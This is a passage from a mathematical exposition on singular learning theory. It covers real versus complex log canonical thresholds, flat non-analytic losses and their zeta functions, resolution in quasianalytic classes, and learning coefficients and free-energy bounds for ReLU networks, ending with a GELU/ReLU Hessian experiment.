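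Products of real linear forms are safe. Kosta and Windisch (2024), in *Classification of real hyperplane singularities by real log canonical thresholds*, show that the thresholds agree if every divisor has a real point. For the multiplicities they require more: any group of divisors that meets at a complex point must also be exactly the group that meets at some real point. Products of real linear forms satisfy both conditions. If $f=\prod L_i^{s_i}$, the threshold is the smallest value of

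$$\frac{\mathrm{codim}\,W}{s(W)},$$

where $W$ runs over the intersections of the hyperplanes $L_i=0$, and $s(W)$ adds up the powers of the forms that vanish on $W$. For a regression with slope $ab(a+b)$ and true slope zero, the three lines give 1 each and the origin gives $\frac23$. Squaring halves the threshold, so $\lambda=\frac13$. Kosta and Windisch also provide a program for this calculation in SageMath, a free mathematics system.

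### What fails when the function changes

Complex thresholds are lower semicontinuous, so a small change to a function cannot lower its threshold at a given point. Algebraic geometers routinely use this property to bound the threshold of a difficult function by that of a simpler limit. Jaudon (November 2026) shows that the real threshold lacks this property.

His first example is $x^2+y^2+tz^2$, with real threshold $\frac32$ for $t>0$ and 1 for $t\le0$. This breaks only the algebraic version of semicontinuity, in which the parameters $t$ with a threshold above a given value must be all but finitely many, or none. In the ordinary sense the family is still lower semicontinuous, because the value at $t=0$ is the smaller one. Another of his examples breaks the ordinary version as well:

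$$f_t=x^2+y^2+z^2+tz .$$

At the origin the real threshold is $\frac32$ for $t=0$ and 1 for every other $t$, however small. The complex threshold is always 1.

Completing the square turns $f_t$ into $x^2+y^2+(z+\frac t2)^2-\frac{t^2}4$. This is the network with shared weights again, with true slope $t^2/4$ and the origin moved to an optimal parameter. When the true slope is positive, $W_0$ is a sphere and $\lambda=\frac12$. When it is zero, the sphere shrinks to a point and $\lambda=\frac34$. A special true function usually lowers the coefficient, but this one raises it, because zero is the smallest slope the network can produce and few parameters give a slope close to zero.

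None of this affects how the local coefficient varies along $W_0$ for one fixed $K$. If $K^{-s}$ is integrable on a neighbourhood of $w$, it is integrable near every point of that neighbourhood, so nearby optimal parameters have coefficients at least as large as the one at $w$. Special points on $W_0$ can therefore have smaller coefficients than their neighbours. The local coefficient is also lower semicontinuous, so it attains its minimum at some point of the compact set $W_0$.

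It does not say which point to try first. Lin conjectures a relation between the local threshold and the order of the function, and infers that the smallest threshold occurs where the order is highest. That inference fails for

$$K=(x^2+y^2+z^2)^2(x-1)^2 .$$

The order is 4 at the origin and 2 on the plane $x=1$, but the coefficients are $\frac34$ and $\frac12$.

Fixing parameters is riskier than moving along $W_0$. Over the complex numbers, restricting a function to a smooth hypersurface cannot raise its threshold, a property related to inversion of adjunction. Fixing a parameter and solving the smaller problem therefore gives a lower bound for the full one. This can fail over the real numbers. Jaudon's counterexample is $x^2+y^2+z^2+w^3$, which has threshold 1, while setting $w=0$ gives $\frac32$. For the squared function, the coefficient is $\frac12$ with $w$ free and $\frac34$ with $w$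 fixed. When $w$ is free, negative values of $w^3$ can cancel the sum of squares, which creates a hypersurface of optimal parameters that is absent from the restricted problem.

### Boundaries and vanishing priors

Complex numbers have no order, so a constraint such as $y\le x$ has no counterpart in the complex theory. Let $K=x^2$ on the region $0\le x\le1$, $0\le y\le x^p$, with a uniform prior and $p>0$. Up to a constant factor, the volume is

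$$\int_0^{\sqrt\varepsilon}x^p\,dx=\frac{\varepsilon^{(p+1)/2}}{p+1},$$

so $\lambda=(p+1)/2$. Without the constraint on $y$ it would be $\frac12$. The region touches the line $x=0$ only at the origin, and $p$ determines how narrow it is there.

Lin proves that shrinking a region can raise the threshold at a boundary point but cannot lower it, since less volume is left near $W_0$. He adds that boundaries matter in model selection because a simple model's parameter space often lies on the boundary of a larger model's. For networks with power activations, Graziani notes that $W_0$ always reaches the boundary of a compact parameter set, because the rescaling symmetries can move an optimal parameter arbitrarily far out. If the derivative loses rank only at parameters on the boundary, $\lambda$ depends on the boundary's shape.

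A prior that vanishes on $W_0$ also removes volume. Take $K=a^2b^4$ on the unit square, where a uniform prior gives $\lambda=\frac14$ and $m=1$. With prior density $2b$,

$$\zeta(z)=\int_0^1a^{2z}\,da\int_0^1 2b^{4z+1}\,db=\frac{1}{(2z+1)^2},$$

so $\lambda=\frac12$ and $m=2$. The density $2a$ would have left $\lambda$ at $\frac14$, because it vanishes on the axis that does not determine the minimum.

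### Using a published complex value

Boundaries and bounded priors can only raise $\lambda$, so the lower bound from the complex threshold still holds when either is present. The following procedure is a safe way to use a published value.

1. Find out whether the value belongs to $K$, to a function $f$ with $K$ comparable to $f^2$, or to the ideal. Leave the first as it is and halve the other two, after checking the paper's convention.
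2. Treat the result as a lower bound on the local coefficient.
3. To turn it into an equality, find a divisor that attains the minimum and has a real point above an optimal parameter in the interior of $W$, where the prior is positive. A matching upper bound obtained in any other way also works.
4. Check $m$ separately. If the thresholds agree, the complex multiplicity is an upper bound on $m$. It is exact if that many minimising divisors meet at a real point that satisfies the conditions in step 3.
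5. Repeat this for the other optimal parameters and take the smallest result.

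## Smooth losses that are not analytic

A function can have derivatives of every order without being analytic. The standard example is

$$K(w)=e^{-1/w^2},\qquad K(0)=0,$$

which is the divergence of a regression with slope $e^{-1/(2w^2)}$ and true slope zero, once we scale the input suitably. All derivatives of $K$ vanish at $w=0$. Its Taylor series there is therefore zero, although $K$ is positive everywhere else. The term for such a function is "flat".

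### A zero of infinite order

Put a uniform prior on the interval from $-1$ to 1. Then $K(w)<\varepsilon$ exactly when $|w|<1/\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, so for small $\varepsilon$

$$V(\varepsilon)=\left(\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\right)^{-1/2}.$$

This shrinks more slowly than any positive power of $\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=0$. At $\varepsilon=10^{-12}$, 19% of the interval has divergence below $\varepsilon$, compared with 0.0001% for $K=w^2$.

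Since $\int e^{-nK}\varphi\,dw$ is about $V(1/n)$, the penalty in the free energy is $\frac12\log\log n$ plus a constant. No analytic $K$ produces this rate, because there is no penalty if $K$ is identically zero, and otherwise $\lambda$ is positive and the penalty grows like $\log n$. At a million samples, $\frac12\log\log n$ is about 1.3, while a regular model with one parameter has $\frac12\log n\approx6.9$. Random data change only the bounded term, because $K$ is the square of the slope and the earlier bound on the noise still applies.

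The zeta function has no pole at $-\lambda=0$. Substituting $t=1/w^2$ gives

$$\zeta(z)=\int_0^1e^{-z/w^2}\,dw=\frac12\int_1^\infty t^{-3/2}e^{-zt}\,dt=1-\sqrt{\pi z}+z-\cdots$$

At $z=0$ the function is finite, but it has a branch point: following it once around zero changes the sign of the square root.

The conclusion of Hironaka's theorem fails for this $K$ because a blow-up cannot remove flatness. If $K$ is flat at zero, then $K\circ g$ is flat at every point that $g$ sends to zero, whereas a product of powers times a nonvanishing factor has a nonzero Taylor series. The proof by induction cannot start because the order of $K$ is infinite. Without normal crossings, $\zeta$ is not guaranteed to have poles. The Noetherian argument that reduced infinitely many power series coefficients to finitely many also used analyticity.

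The formula linking the volume to $\int e^{-nK}\varphi\,dw$ and the comparison rule both hold for any measurable $K\ge0$. A smooth $K$ that is comparable to an analytic function therefore has the same $\lambda$ and $m$ as that function. For example, $w^2+e^{-1/w^2}$ is comparable to $w^2$. Flat terms affect $\lambda$ and $m$ only where the rest of $K$ is too small to dominate them.

### Flat terms next to a monomial

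This happens in $K=y^2+e^{-1/x^2}$, which vanishes only at the origin. The first term controls $y$ but leaves $x$ to the flat term. Because $K$ is a sum of functions of separate variables, the penalties add up to

$$\tfrac12\log n+\tfrac12\log\log n .$$

Let $K(x,y)=y^2+e^{-1/x^2}$. The volume of the region where $K<\varepsilon$ is approximately $\sqrt\varepsilon\,(\log\frac1\varepsilon)^{-1/2}$, up to a constant factor, as if $m$ were $\frac12$. The coefficient of $\log\log n$, which is $-(m-1)$, would then be $\frac12$, but in an analytic model it is never positive. Blowing up the origin with $x=u$, $y=uv$ gives $K=u^2(v^2+u^{-2}e^{-1/u^2})$. Dividing a flat function by $u^2$ leaves it flat, so the second factor has the same form as $K$, and further blow-ups repeat the pattern.

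Kamimoto and Nose (2018), in *Non-polar singularities of local zeta functions in some smooth case*, analysed a family that contains this example:

$$f=x^ay^b+x^ay^{b-q}e^{-1/|x|^p},\qquad a<b,\quad b\ge2,\quad q\text{ even},\quad 2\le q\le b,\quad p>0 .$$

They computed how $\zeta$ behaves as $z$ approaches $-1/b$ from the right along the real axis. If $p>1-a/b$, it grows like $(bz+1)^{-1+(1-a/b)/p}$, where the exponent lies strictly between $-1$ and $0$. If $p=1-a/b$, it grows logarithmically, and for smaller $p$ it tends to a finite limit. Near a pole, $\zeta$ would grow like a negative integer power of $bz+1$, so the singularity at $-1/b$ is not a pole. For $y^2+e^{-1/x^2}$ the exponent is $-\frac12$, which matches the fractional "multiplicity" in the volume.

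Behaviour along the real axis does not show what kind of singularity this is. Nose (2022), in *Meromorphic continuation and non-polar singularities of local zeta functions*, lists as open whether such singularities are isolated. For $y^2+e^{-1/x^2}$ with a uniform prior on the unit square, we can find out by integrating over $y$ first. With $E=e^{-1/x^2}$,

$$\int_0^1(y^2+E)^z\,dy=C(z)\,E^{z+1/2}+\sum_{k\ge0}\binom zk\frac{E^k}{2z-2k+1},\qquad C(z)=\frac{\sqrt\pi\,\Gamma(-z-\frac12)}{2\,\Gamma(-z)} .$$

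Integrating $E^{z+1/2}$ over $x$ gives the earlier one-parameter zeta function, evaluated at $z+\frac12$. Its square root remains when we add the terms, and near $z=-\frac12$ the result is approximately $\sqrt{\pi/2}\,(2z+1)^{-1/2}$. This singularity is a branch point and is not isolated.

### How far the zeta function continues

A flat term does not always affect the leading behaviour. In *Meromorphy of local zeta functions in smooth model cases*, Kamimoto and Nose (2019) studied functions of the form $u(x,y)\,x^ay^b$ plus a flat term, with $u(0,0)\ne0$ and $1\le a\le b$. By Taylor's formula, we can absorb part of the flat term into $u$. This leaves a sum of terms $y^jg_j(x)$ with $j<b$, a sum of terms $x^jh_j(y)$ with $j<a$, both, or neither, where the $g_j$ and $h_j$ are flat. In every case, $\zeta$ is holomorphic for $\mathrm{Re}\,z>-1/b$. The table shows how much further $\zeta$ extends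 as a meromorphic function.

| Remaining flat terms | Region where $\zeta$ has at worst poles |
|---|---|
| None | The whole plane |
| $y^jg_j(x)$ | At least $\mathrm{Re}\,z>-1/b$ |
| $x^jh_j(y)$ | At least $\mathrm{Re}\,z>-1/a$ |
| Both | At least $\mathrm{Re}\,z>-1/b$ |

The terms $y^jg_j(x)$ disturb the line $y=0$, where the monomial vanishes to order $b$, and the terms $x^jh_j(y)$ disturb the line $x=0$, where it vanishes to order $a$. If $a<b$ and only the terms $x^jh_j(y)$ are present, they do not affect the leading pole at $-1/b$, so $\lambda$ and $m$ keep their usual values.

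Nose constructed examples in which these regions cannot be enlarged. One is $K=y^4(x^2+e^{-1/|y|^p})$. Its zeta function $\zeta$ has a simple pole at $-\frac14$, so $\lambda=\frac14$ and $m=1$, as for $x^2y^4$. But near $-\frac12$, $\zeta$ grows like the distance to $-\frac12$ raised to the power $-(1+1/p)$. For $p=\frac23$ that power is $-\frac52$, whereas the zeta function of an analytic $K$ in two variables has no pole of order above 2. The flat term therefore affects the lower-order terms of the volume without changing the leading one.

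### Almost resolution in two dimensions

Kamimoto (2022), in *Resolution of singularities for C^∞ functions and meromorphy of local zeta functions*, extended this to every smooth function of two variables that is not flat at the origin. Finitely many blow-ups bring such a function, near each point above the origin, either into normal crossing form or into the form

$$x^a\,v(x,y)\Big(y^m+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\varepsilon_i(x)\,y^{m-i}\Big).$$

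Here $v$ has no zeros and every $\varepsilon_i$ is flat. Kamimoto calls this an almost resolution. The Jacobian is a power of $x$ times a nonvanishing factor. If the function is analytic, all the $\varepsilon_i$ are zero and the form is an ordinary normal crossing.

To continue $\zeta$, he cuts out a thin region around the curve $y=0$, where $|y|\le|x|^N$ for a large $N$. Outside it, the flat terms are negligible and the usual chart calculation works. Inside it, the $m$-th derivative in $y$ of the factor in parentheses stays away from zero. This limits how small that factor can be on average, so the thin region creates no singularity at any given $z$ with $\mathrm{Re}\,z>-1/m$ once $N$ is large enough.

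The outcome depends on two numbers computable from the Taylor series. The first, $\mu_0$, is the highest multiplicity of a real branch of the series' zero set. If $\mu_0$ is 0 or 1, $\zeta$ extends to the whole plane with only poles. Otherwise, it extends with only poles at least to $\mathrm{Re}\,z>-1/\mu_0$. The second, $\delta_0$, is the largest Newton distance over all smooth coordinate systems. A theorem of Greenblatt, which Kamimoto quotes, gives the integrability threshold as $1/\delta_0$. So for smooth functions of two variables, the exponent $\lambda$ still depends only on the Taylor series, as long as that series is not zero.

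If $\mu_0<\delta_0$, the leading singularity lies inside the region where the only possible singularities are poles. For the squared cusp, $\mu_0=2$ and $\delta_0=\frac{12}5$, so every smooth $K$ with the Taylor series of $(y^2-x^3)^2$ has $\lambda=\frac5{12}$ and $m=1$, regardless of its flat terms. The function $y^2+e^{-1/x^2}$ has $\mu_0=\delta_0=2$, so the theorem gives no information about its leading singularity. Kamimoto's theorem covers only two variables, but he expects almost resolution to extend to more.

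### Continuation to a slit plane

Kamimoto, Mizuno and Nose (August 2026) asked in *Analytic continuation of local zeta functions to a slit complex plane* when $\zeta$ extends holomorphically to the complex plane cut along the real axis from $-\lambda$ to $-\infty$. Such a continuation can have a branch point at $-\lambda$ but no singularities off the real axis. The two explicit zeta functions above both have such a continuation.

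Their theorem for one variable assumes that $f'$ is nonzero away from $x=0$ and that $f/f'$ has a limit as $x$ approaches zero from each side. Flat functions such as $e^{-1/|x|^\alpha}$ satisfy these conditions. But the theorem is false as stated. For small $x>0$, let $f(x)=e^{-y}$, where $y$ solves

$$x=\int_y^\infty\frac{2+\cos t}{(1+t)^2}\,dt,$$

and set $f(-x)=f(x)$. This $f$ is smooth and flat at zero, and for $x>0$ the ratio $f/f'$ is $(2+\cos y)/(1+y)^2$, which tends to zero. With a prior that is constant near zero, $\zeta$ contains the integrals of $e^{-(z-i)y}/(1+y)^2$ and $e^{-(z+i)y}/(1+y)^2$ over large $y$. These have logarithmic singularities at $z=i$ and $z=-i$, which are not on the cut.

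The gap is in the step that bounds the $k$-th derivative of $\zeta$ by approximating a continuous function with a polynomial. The bound holds only for a fixed polynomial, but the proof uses a different one for each $k$.

Singularities off the real axis make the volume oscillate. With $\ell=\log\frac1\varepsilon$ and a uniform density on the positive side, the volume for this $f$ is $2/(1+\ell)-\sin\ell/(1+\ell)^2$ plus smaller terms. For analytic $K$, all poles are real, so the volume cannot oscillate in this way.

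### Classes without flat functions

Resolution of singularities also holds for some classes of functions larger than the analytic functions. The proof in Bierstone and Milman's *Resolution of singularities in Denjoy-Carleman classes* requires the class to contain the polynomials and be closed under composition, differentiation, inverse maps and division by a coordinate. The class must also be quasianalytic, which means that a function with zero Taylor series at a point vanishes near that point.

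These conditions correspond to steps in the proof of Hironaka's theorem. Quasianalyticity makes the order finite. Composition and division let us substitute a blow-up and factor out the exceptional divisor. Differentiation and the inverse function theorem give the hypersurface of maximal contact.

Denjoy–Carleman classes satisfy the conditions if their derivatives grow slowly enough. Such a class consists of functions with

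$$\frac{|\partial^\alpha f|}{\alpha!}\le A\,B^{|\alpha|}\,m_{|\alpha|}$$

on each compact set, for an increasing sequence $m_k$ with suitable regularity. A constant sequence gives the analytic functions. The class is quasianalytic exactly when $\sum_k m_k/((k+1)m_{k+1})$ diverges. This allows $m_k=(\log k)^k$ for large $k$, but not $m_k=\sqrt{k!}$, the growth rate for $e^{-1/w^2}$. *Composite quasianalytic functions* (2017) gives a second main example: smooth functions definable in a polynomially bounded o-minimal structure, a framework that excludes infinitely oscillating functions and growth faster than every power.

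In these classes, Bierstone and Milman bring the function and the Jacobian into normal crossing form simultaneously. The chart calculation for $\zeta$ then needs only smooth factors, so $\lambda$ is again a positive rational number and $m$ an integer. *Sharp Estimates for Blowing Down Functions in a Denjoy-Carleman Class* (2020) shows that solutions obtained by resolution are generally less regular, belonging to a class with faster-growing derivatives. This loss does not affect $\lambda$ or $m$. A more serious obstacle is that nobody knows whether the rings of functions in these classes are Noetherian, so the reduction to finitely many generators may fail.

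Kamimoto and Nose (2012), in *Toric resolution of singularities in a certain class of C^∞ functions*, extended the Newton polyhedron rule to non-degenerate functions in a class that includes the Denjoy–Carleman classes and every smooth function whose Taylor series contains a pure power of each variable. Those pure powers dominate any flat terms. The example $y^2+e^{-1/x^2}$ has no pure power of $x$ in its Taylor series and does not belong to the class.

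### Which network parts are analytic

Sums, products and compositions of analytic functions are analytic, and so are quotients with nonzero denominators. We can therefore check a network one part at a time.

| Part | Analytic? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layers, embeddings, residual connections | Yes | Polynomial in weights and inputs |
| tanh, sigmoid | Yes | Quotients of exponentials with positive denominators |
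| GELU, $x\Phi(x)$ | Yes | The normal distribution function $\Phi$ is analytic |
| SiLU, $x/(1+e^{-x})$ | Yes | Positive denominator |
| Softmax | Yes | Positive denominator |
| Layer normalisation, with $\epsilon>0$ added to the variance | Yes | The square root stays away from zero |
| Layer normalisation without $\epsilon$ | Except at zero variance | The output has no limit there |
| ReLU | Except at input 0 | Kink |
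| Max-pooling | Except at ties for the maximum | Kink where the largest input changes |
| Quantisation | Except at rounding thresholds | Jumps |

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to prove that a transformer's final hidden state is analytic in its parameters if the activation function is analytic and layer normalisation includes $\epsilon>0$. With a finite vocabulary and a bounded context length, $K$ is an average over finitely many sequences, so it is analytic too.

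With continuous inputs, averaging can destroy analyticity even when every part of the network is analytic. For $y=a\tanh(bx)+\text{noise}$ with true function zero and standard normal inputs, $K$ is proportional to $a^2\,\mathbb{E}[\tanh^2(bx)]$, and the Taylor series of the expectation is

$$b^2-2b^4+\tfrac{17}3b^6-\tfrac{62}3b^8+\cdots$$

The moments of $x$ grow so fast that this series diverges for every $b\ne0$, so $K$ is smooth but not analytic at $b=0$. Bounded inputs avoid the problem, as do sine units, for which the expectation is $\frac12(1-e^{-2b^2})$. For tanh with normal inputs, $K$ is still comparable to $a^2b^2$ on a bounded range of $b$, so $\lambda$ and $m$ do not change.

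## ReLU networks

A ReLU unit outputs $\max(0,u)$, where the pre-activation $u$ is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a bias. For a fixed input, the parameter space divides into finitely many pieces, and on each piece the network's output is a polynomial in the weights. The output has kinks where some unit's pre-activation is zero. These kinks are usually in different places for different inputs, so averaging over inputs tends to smooth them.

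*Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) gives a small example. Fit $b$ in $\max(0,x-b)$ when its true value is zero and $x$ is uniform between $-N$ and $N$. Up to a constant factor,

$$K(b)=\begin{cases}Nb^2-\frac23b^3 & 0\le b\le N,\\[2pt] Nb^2-\frac13b^3 & -N\le b\le0.\end{cases}$$

The left and right second derivatives of $K$ agree at $b=0$ but the third derivatives do not, so $K$ is not analytic there. However, $K$ is still comparable to $b^2$ near $b=0$, so the volume of the set where $K<\varepsilon$ scales as $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, which gives $\lambda=\frac12$ and $m=1$.

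Averaging over inputs smooths $K$ less when every input has its kink at the same parameter value. In $a\max(0,bx)$ the kink is at $b=0$ for every $x$. Suppose the true function is zero. If the inputs are symmetric about zero, $K$ is a constant times $a^2b^2$ on both sides of $b=0$. If all inputs are positive, $K$ has this form only for $b>0$ and is zero for $b\le 0$.

### A unit that is switched off

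Take $y=a\max(0,bx)+\text{noise}$ with $x>0$, noise of variance 1 and a true function of zero. After scaling the input so that $\mathbb{E}[x^2]=2$,

$$K(a,b)=a^2\max(0,b)^2 .$$

This vanishes on the line $a=0$ and on the whole half-plane $b\le0$, where the unit is inactive on every input. With a uniform prior on the square from $-1$ to 1,

$$V(\varepsilon)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\sqrt\varepsilon\left(1+\tfrac12\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\right).$$

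The volume tends to $\frac12$ instead of zero, so $\lambda=0$. Since $K_n$ is also zero on the half-plane, the free energy is $nL_n(w_0)+\log2$ plus a term that vanishes as $n$ grows.

A nonzero analytic function on a connected domain cannot vanish on a nonempty open set. If it did, its Taylor series would be zero at every point of that set. The set of points with zero Taylor series is both open and closed, so it would be the whole domain. The smooth flat functions of the previous section had zero Taylor series only at isolated points or along thin sets, and their penalty still grew, like $\log\log n$.

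The zeta function gives the wrong answer here. When $\mathrm{Re}\,z>0$, $K^z$ is zero on the inactive half-plane, so the integral ignores half of the prior:

$$\zeta(z)=\frac{1/2}{(2z+1)^2}.$$

Its largest pole would give $\lambda=\frac12$ and $m=2$, which describes only the active half.

With a bias, the range of the inputs matters. The unit $a\max(0,bx+c)$ is inactive on all inputs between $-1$ and 1 whenever $c<-|b|$, which is again an open set. Gaussian inputs have no bound, so some of them activate the unit unless $b=0$. But they are rare, and for $c<0$

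$$K\le\tfrac14\,a^2b^2e^{-c^2/(2b^2)} .$$

This is flat at $b=0$. The volume shrinks like $(\log\frac1\varepsilon)^{-1/2}$, so $\lambda$ is still zero.

### Bounding the free energy without a resolution

Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, use inactive units to bound the free energy of networks that are larger than necessary. Number the layers from the inputs (layer 1) to the outputs. The true function is a ReLU network with $N^*$ layers of widths $H_k^*$, and the model has $N\ge N^*$ layers of widths $H_k$, with the same inputs and outputs. Each hidden layer of the model must be at least as wide as the corresponding true one, and any extra layers at least as wide as the last true hidden layer. The noise is Gaussian, the inputs have a finite second moment, and the prior is bounded below by a positive constant on the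 parameters used in the proof. If the inputs are bounded or never negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}[F_n]\le nS+\lambda_{\mathrm{ReLU}}\log n+C,\qquad \lambda_{\mathrm{ReLU}}=\frac12\sum_{k=2}^{N^*}H_k^*\left(H_{k-1}^*+1\right),$$

where $S$ is the entropy of the outputs given the inputs. The sum counts the weights and biases of the true network. For a true network with 10 inputs, 5 hidden units and 1 output it is 61, so the coefficient of $\log n$ is at most 30.5, however wide or deep the model is.

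The proof begins with the Jensen bound, which replaces $K_n$ by $K$. It then restricts the integral of $e^{-nK}\varphi$ to a set of parameters where $K \le C/n$ for some constant $C$, so that only the volume of this set matters. The weights in the set fall into three groups.

- Weights that reproduce the true network must be within $n^{-1/2}$ of their true values. Each contributes a factor of $n^{-1/2}$ to the volume.
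- Surplus units get negative incoming weights and a negative bias. Their inputs come from earlier ReLU units and are never negative, so the surplus units output zero. Their weights can vary over intervals that do not shrink, in most cases including the outgoing ones.
- In the extra layers, the weights that carry the signal stay near the identity matrix, with positive biases. All pre-activations on this path are positive, so these layers act linearly and the last layer can undo them.

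The first hidden layer receives the raw inputs, which may be negative and unbounded. A surplus unit there might be active, so Nagayasu and Watanabe require its outgoing weights to be small. This adds $\frac12H_3^*(H_2-H_2^*)$ to the coefficient.

For Gaussian inputs, that addition is avoidable. If a surplus unit has a negative bias and incoming weights of size at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{\log n}$, its mean squared output is below $1/n$ and its outgoing weights are unconstrained. Each surplus unit then contributes $\frac12H_1\log\log n$, which grows more slowly than $\frac12H_3^*\log n$ but is larger at realistic sample sizes when there are many inputs.

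The theorem gives only an upper bound, which can be lowered using ReLU's scaling symmetry. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by $\alpha>0$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $\alpha$ leaves the function unchanged. Each hidden unit of the true network therefore has one free direction, and each of these directions lowers the bound by $\frac12$. In the example with 61 parameters, the coefficient is at most 28.

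### Splitting the inputs into activation regions

Aoyagi's 2025 paper aims at exact values by reducing ReLU networks to linear ones. The argument has four steps.

1. Divide the inputs into regions according to which units are active. On each region the network's output is a polynomial in the inputs, with coefficients that are polynomials in the weights.
2. Delete every unit that outputs zero on all inputs for all parameters near the chosen optimum. For example, with non-negative inputs, a unit with pre-activation $-x_1-x_2-1$ goes.
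3. Write $K$ as a sum of integrals over the regions. On each one, the Gram matrix argument replaces the integral by the sum of squared coefficients.
4. Subtract the polynomials of neighbouring regions. What remains is the contribution of the units that switch on between them, so the ideal splits into one part for each group of units that switch on together.

Each group then behaves like a linear network with one hidden layer, and the sum rule combines the groups. With $N$ inputs, $M$ outputs and groups of $h_i$ units,

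$$\lambda=\sum_i\lambda_{\mathrm{lin}}(M,h_i,N+1,r_i),\qquad m=1+\sum_i(m_i-1),$$

where $r_i$ is the rank of the true linear map for group $i$, and the extra input carries the bias. A group with a single unit and rank 1 contributes $(M+N)/2$. That is half the unit's $M+N+1$ parameters, less $\frac12$ for the scaling symmetry.

The proof treats the regions as fixed, but their boundaries move with the weights. This causes no trouble when every group contains one unit, because the error near a moving boundary is then no larger than the change in the coefficients. It matters when several units share a kink. Suppose the truth is $\max(0,x)$ with $x$ uniform between $-1$ and 1, and consider

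$$p_1\max(0,x-t_1)+p_2\max(0,x-t_2)$$

near $t_1=t_2=0$, with $p_1$ and $p_2$ positive. To the right of both kinks, the function is correct if $p_1+p_2=1$ and $p_1t_1+p_2t_2=0$. These two equations give $\lambda=1$, which is also the value from the formula. But the kinks can move apart while both equations hold. The function is then wrong between them, by an amount proportional to $t_1$ on an interval of length proportional to $|t_1|$, which adds $|t_1|^3$ to $K$. The local coefficient is therefore $\frac12+\frac12+\frac13=\frac43$.

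In general, if no unit has a pre-activation of zero on a whole region, $K$ is at least a constant times the sum of squared coefficients, because we can shrink each region slightly so that its boundary stays outside the smaller region. The formula is then a lower bound on the local coefficient. In the example, the global coefficient is still 1, because the second unit can be inactive on every input. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* credits Aoyagi with the learning coefficient for ReLU activations, but the proof does not establish it when units share a moving kink.

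### Volumes of piecewise analytic functions

Another way to study ReLU networks is to use semialgebraic geometry, which allows functions defined in pieces, instead of resolution. A set is semialgebraic if finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities describe it, and a function is semialgebraic if its graph is. *Existence, uniqueness, and convergence rates for gradient flows* (2021) proves that the expected squared loss of a ReLU network is semialgebraic in the weights when the inputs lie in a box and both their density and the true function are piecewise polynomial. *On the existence of global minima and convergence analyses for gradient descent* (2021) proves the same for deep networks.

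Globally subanalytic functions form a larger class, which also allows analytic functions restricted to boxes. Georges Comte, Jean-Marie Lion and Jean-Philippe Rolin proved that if a subanalytic set depends on parameters and its volume is finite, the volume is a finite sum of products of subanalytic functions of the parameters and logarithms of such functions. *Stability under integration of sums of products of real globally subanalytic functions…* (Cluckers and Miller, 2009) proved that the class of such sums is closed under integration, so the prior can also contain logarithms.

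If $K$ is subanalytic, we can apply the volume theorem to the sets $\{K<\varepsilon\}$, with $\varepsilon$ as the parameter. Near zero, a subanalytic function of one variable is a convergent series in a fractional power of $\varepsilon$. The volume therefore has the same leading form as for analytic $K$, with a rational $\lambda\ge0$ and a positive integer $m$. Unlike in the analytic case, $\lambda$ can be zero, which happens exactly when $W_0$ has positive prior volume.

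Cluckers and Miller use cells in place of charts. They cut the space into finitely many cells on which each function is a sum of simple terms, and each term is a product of rational powers, powers of logarithms and a factor that never vanishes. They then integrate one variable at a time, and integrating a term like $1/y$ produces a logarithm. *Mellin transforms of power-constructible functions* (2023) extends the approach to integrals with complex powers, which include the zeta function.

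The result also covers input densities that are not polynomial, such as a Gaussian truncated to a box. Each activation region divides into simplices whose corners depend semialgebraically on the weights. For this density, the integral over a simplex is an analytic function of its corners, so $K$ is subanalytic.

For untruncated Gaussian inputs, however, the unit with a bias had a volume proportional to $(\log\frac1\varepsilon)^{-1/2}$. This is not the required form, so no extension of the theorem could cover that case. Networks with one hidden layer and no biases avoid this problem, because for standard normal inputs $K$ depends only on the outgoing weights, the lengths of the incoming weight vectors and the angles between them.

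### What happens to the noise

The volume theorems concern $K$, not $K_n$. Jensen's inequality still gives an upper bound on the average free energy, but the earlier proof of the lower bound fails because it needs the normalised noise $\xi_n$ to have a finite maximum. With one input and a true function of zero, three ReLU units can form a triangular bump of width $d$ around a single data point. As $d$ shrinks, $\xi_n$ grows like $1/\sqrt{nd}$, so it has no finite maximum. These bumps may have little effect on the integral, since both $K$ and their prior volume are tiny, but the lower bound still needs a different proof.

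A short argument works if we raise the likelihood to a power $\beta$ strictly between 0 and 1. Let the noise have variance 1, let the model contain the truth, and let $h(x,w)$ be the difference between the fitted and true functions, which we assume to be bounded. Averaging over the Gaussian noise gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\beta nK_n(w)}\right]=\left(\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\beta(1-\beta)h(X,w)^2/2}\right]\right)^n\le e^{-c\,nK(w)}$$

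for some $c>0$. Integrating over the prior bounds the expected value of $\int e^{-\beta nK_n}\varphi\,dw$ by a constant times $n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$. By Markov's inequality, minus the logarithm of this integral is at least $\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n$ minus a term bounded in probability. Jensen's inequality supplies the matching upper bound. No analyticity is necessary. At $\beta=1$, the ordinary posterior, the factor $\beta(1-\beta)$ vanishes and the argument gives no lower bound.

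### An experiment with GELU and ReLU

Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, tested whether the rank of the Hessian at a local minimum is at most $2\lambda$. Their theorem assumes an analytic loss. They compared networks that use GELU, which is analytic, with networks that use ReLU, which is not. Each network had three inputs and one output, and the true function was zero. The networks had one hidden layer of 5 units, one of 10 units, or five hidden layers of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 units.

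For each network, they chose five parameters that compute the zero function. At the $i$-th parameter, the first $i-1$ units of the last hidden layer have zero incoming weights and the remaining units have zero outgoing weights. All other weights are random. At each parameter, they estimated $\lambda$ with 2,500 Langevin steps on 1,024 Gaussian inputs, discarding the first 750 steps, and compared $2\hat\lambda$ with the Hessian's eigenvalues.

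For GELU, $2\hat\lambda$ was roughly an upper bound on the number of large eigenvalues. For ReLU, the results did not clearly support this inequality, which Muta and Imaizumi attribute to the fact that ReLU is not analytic.

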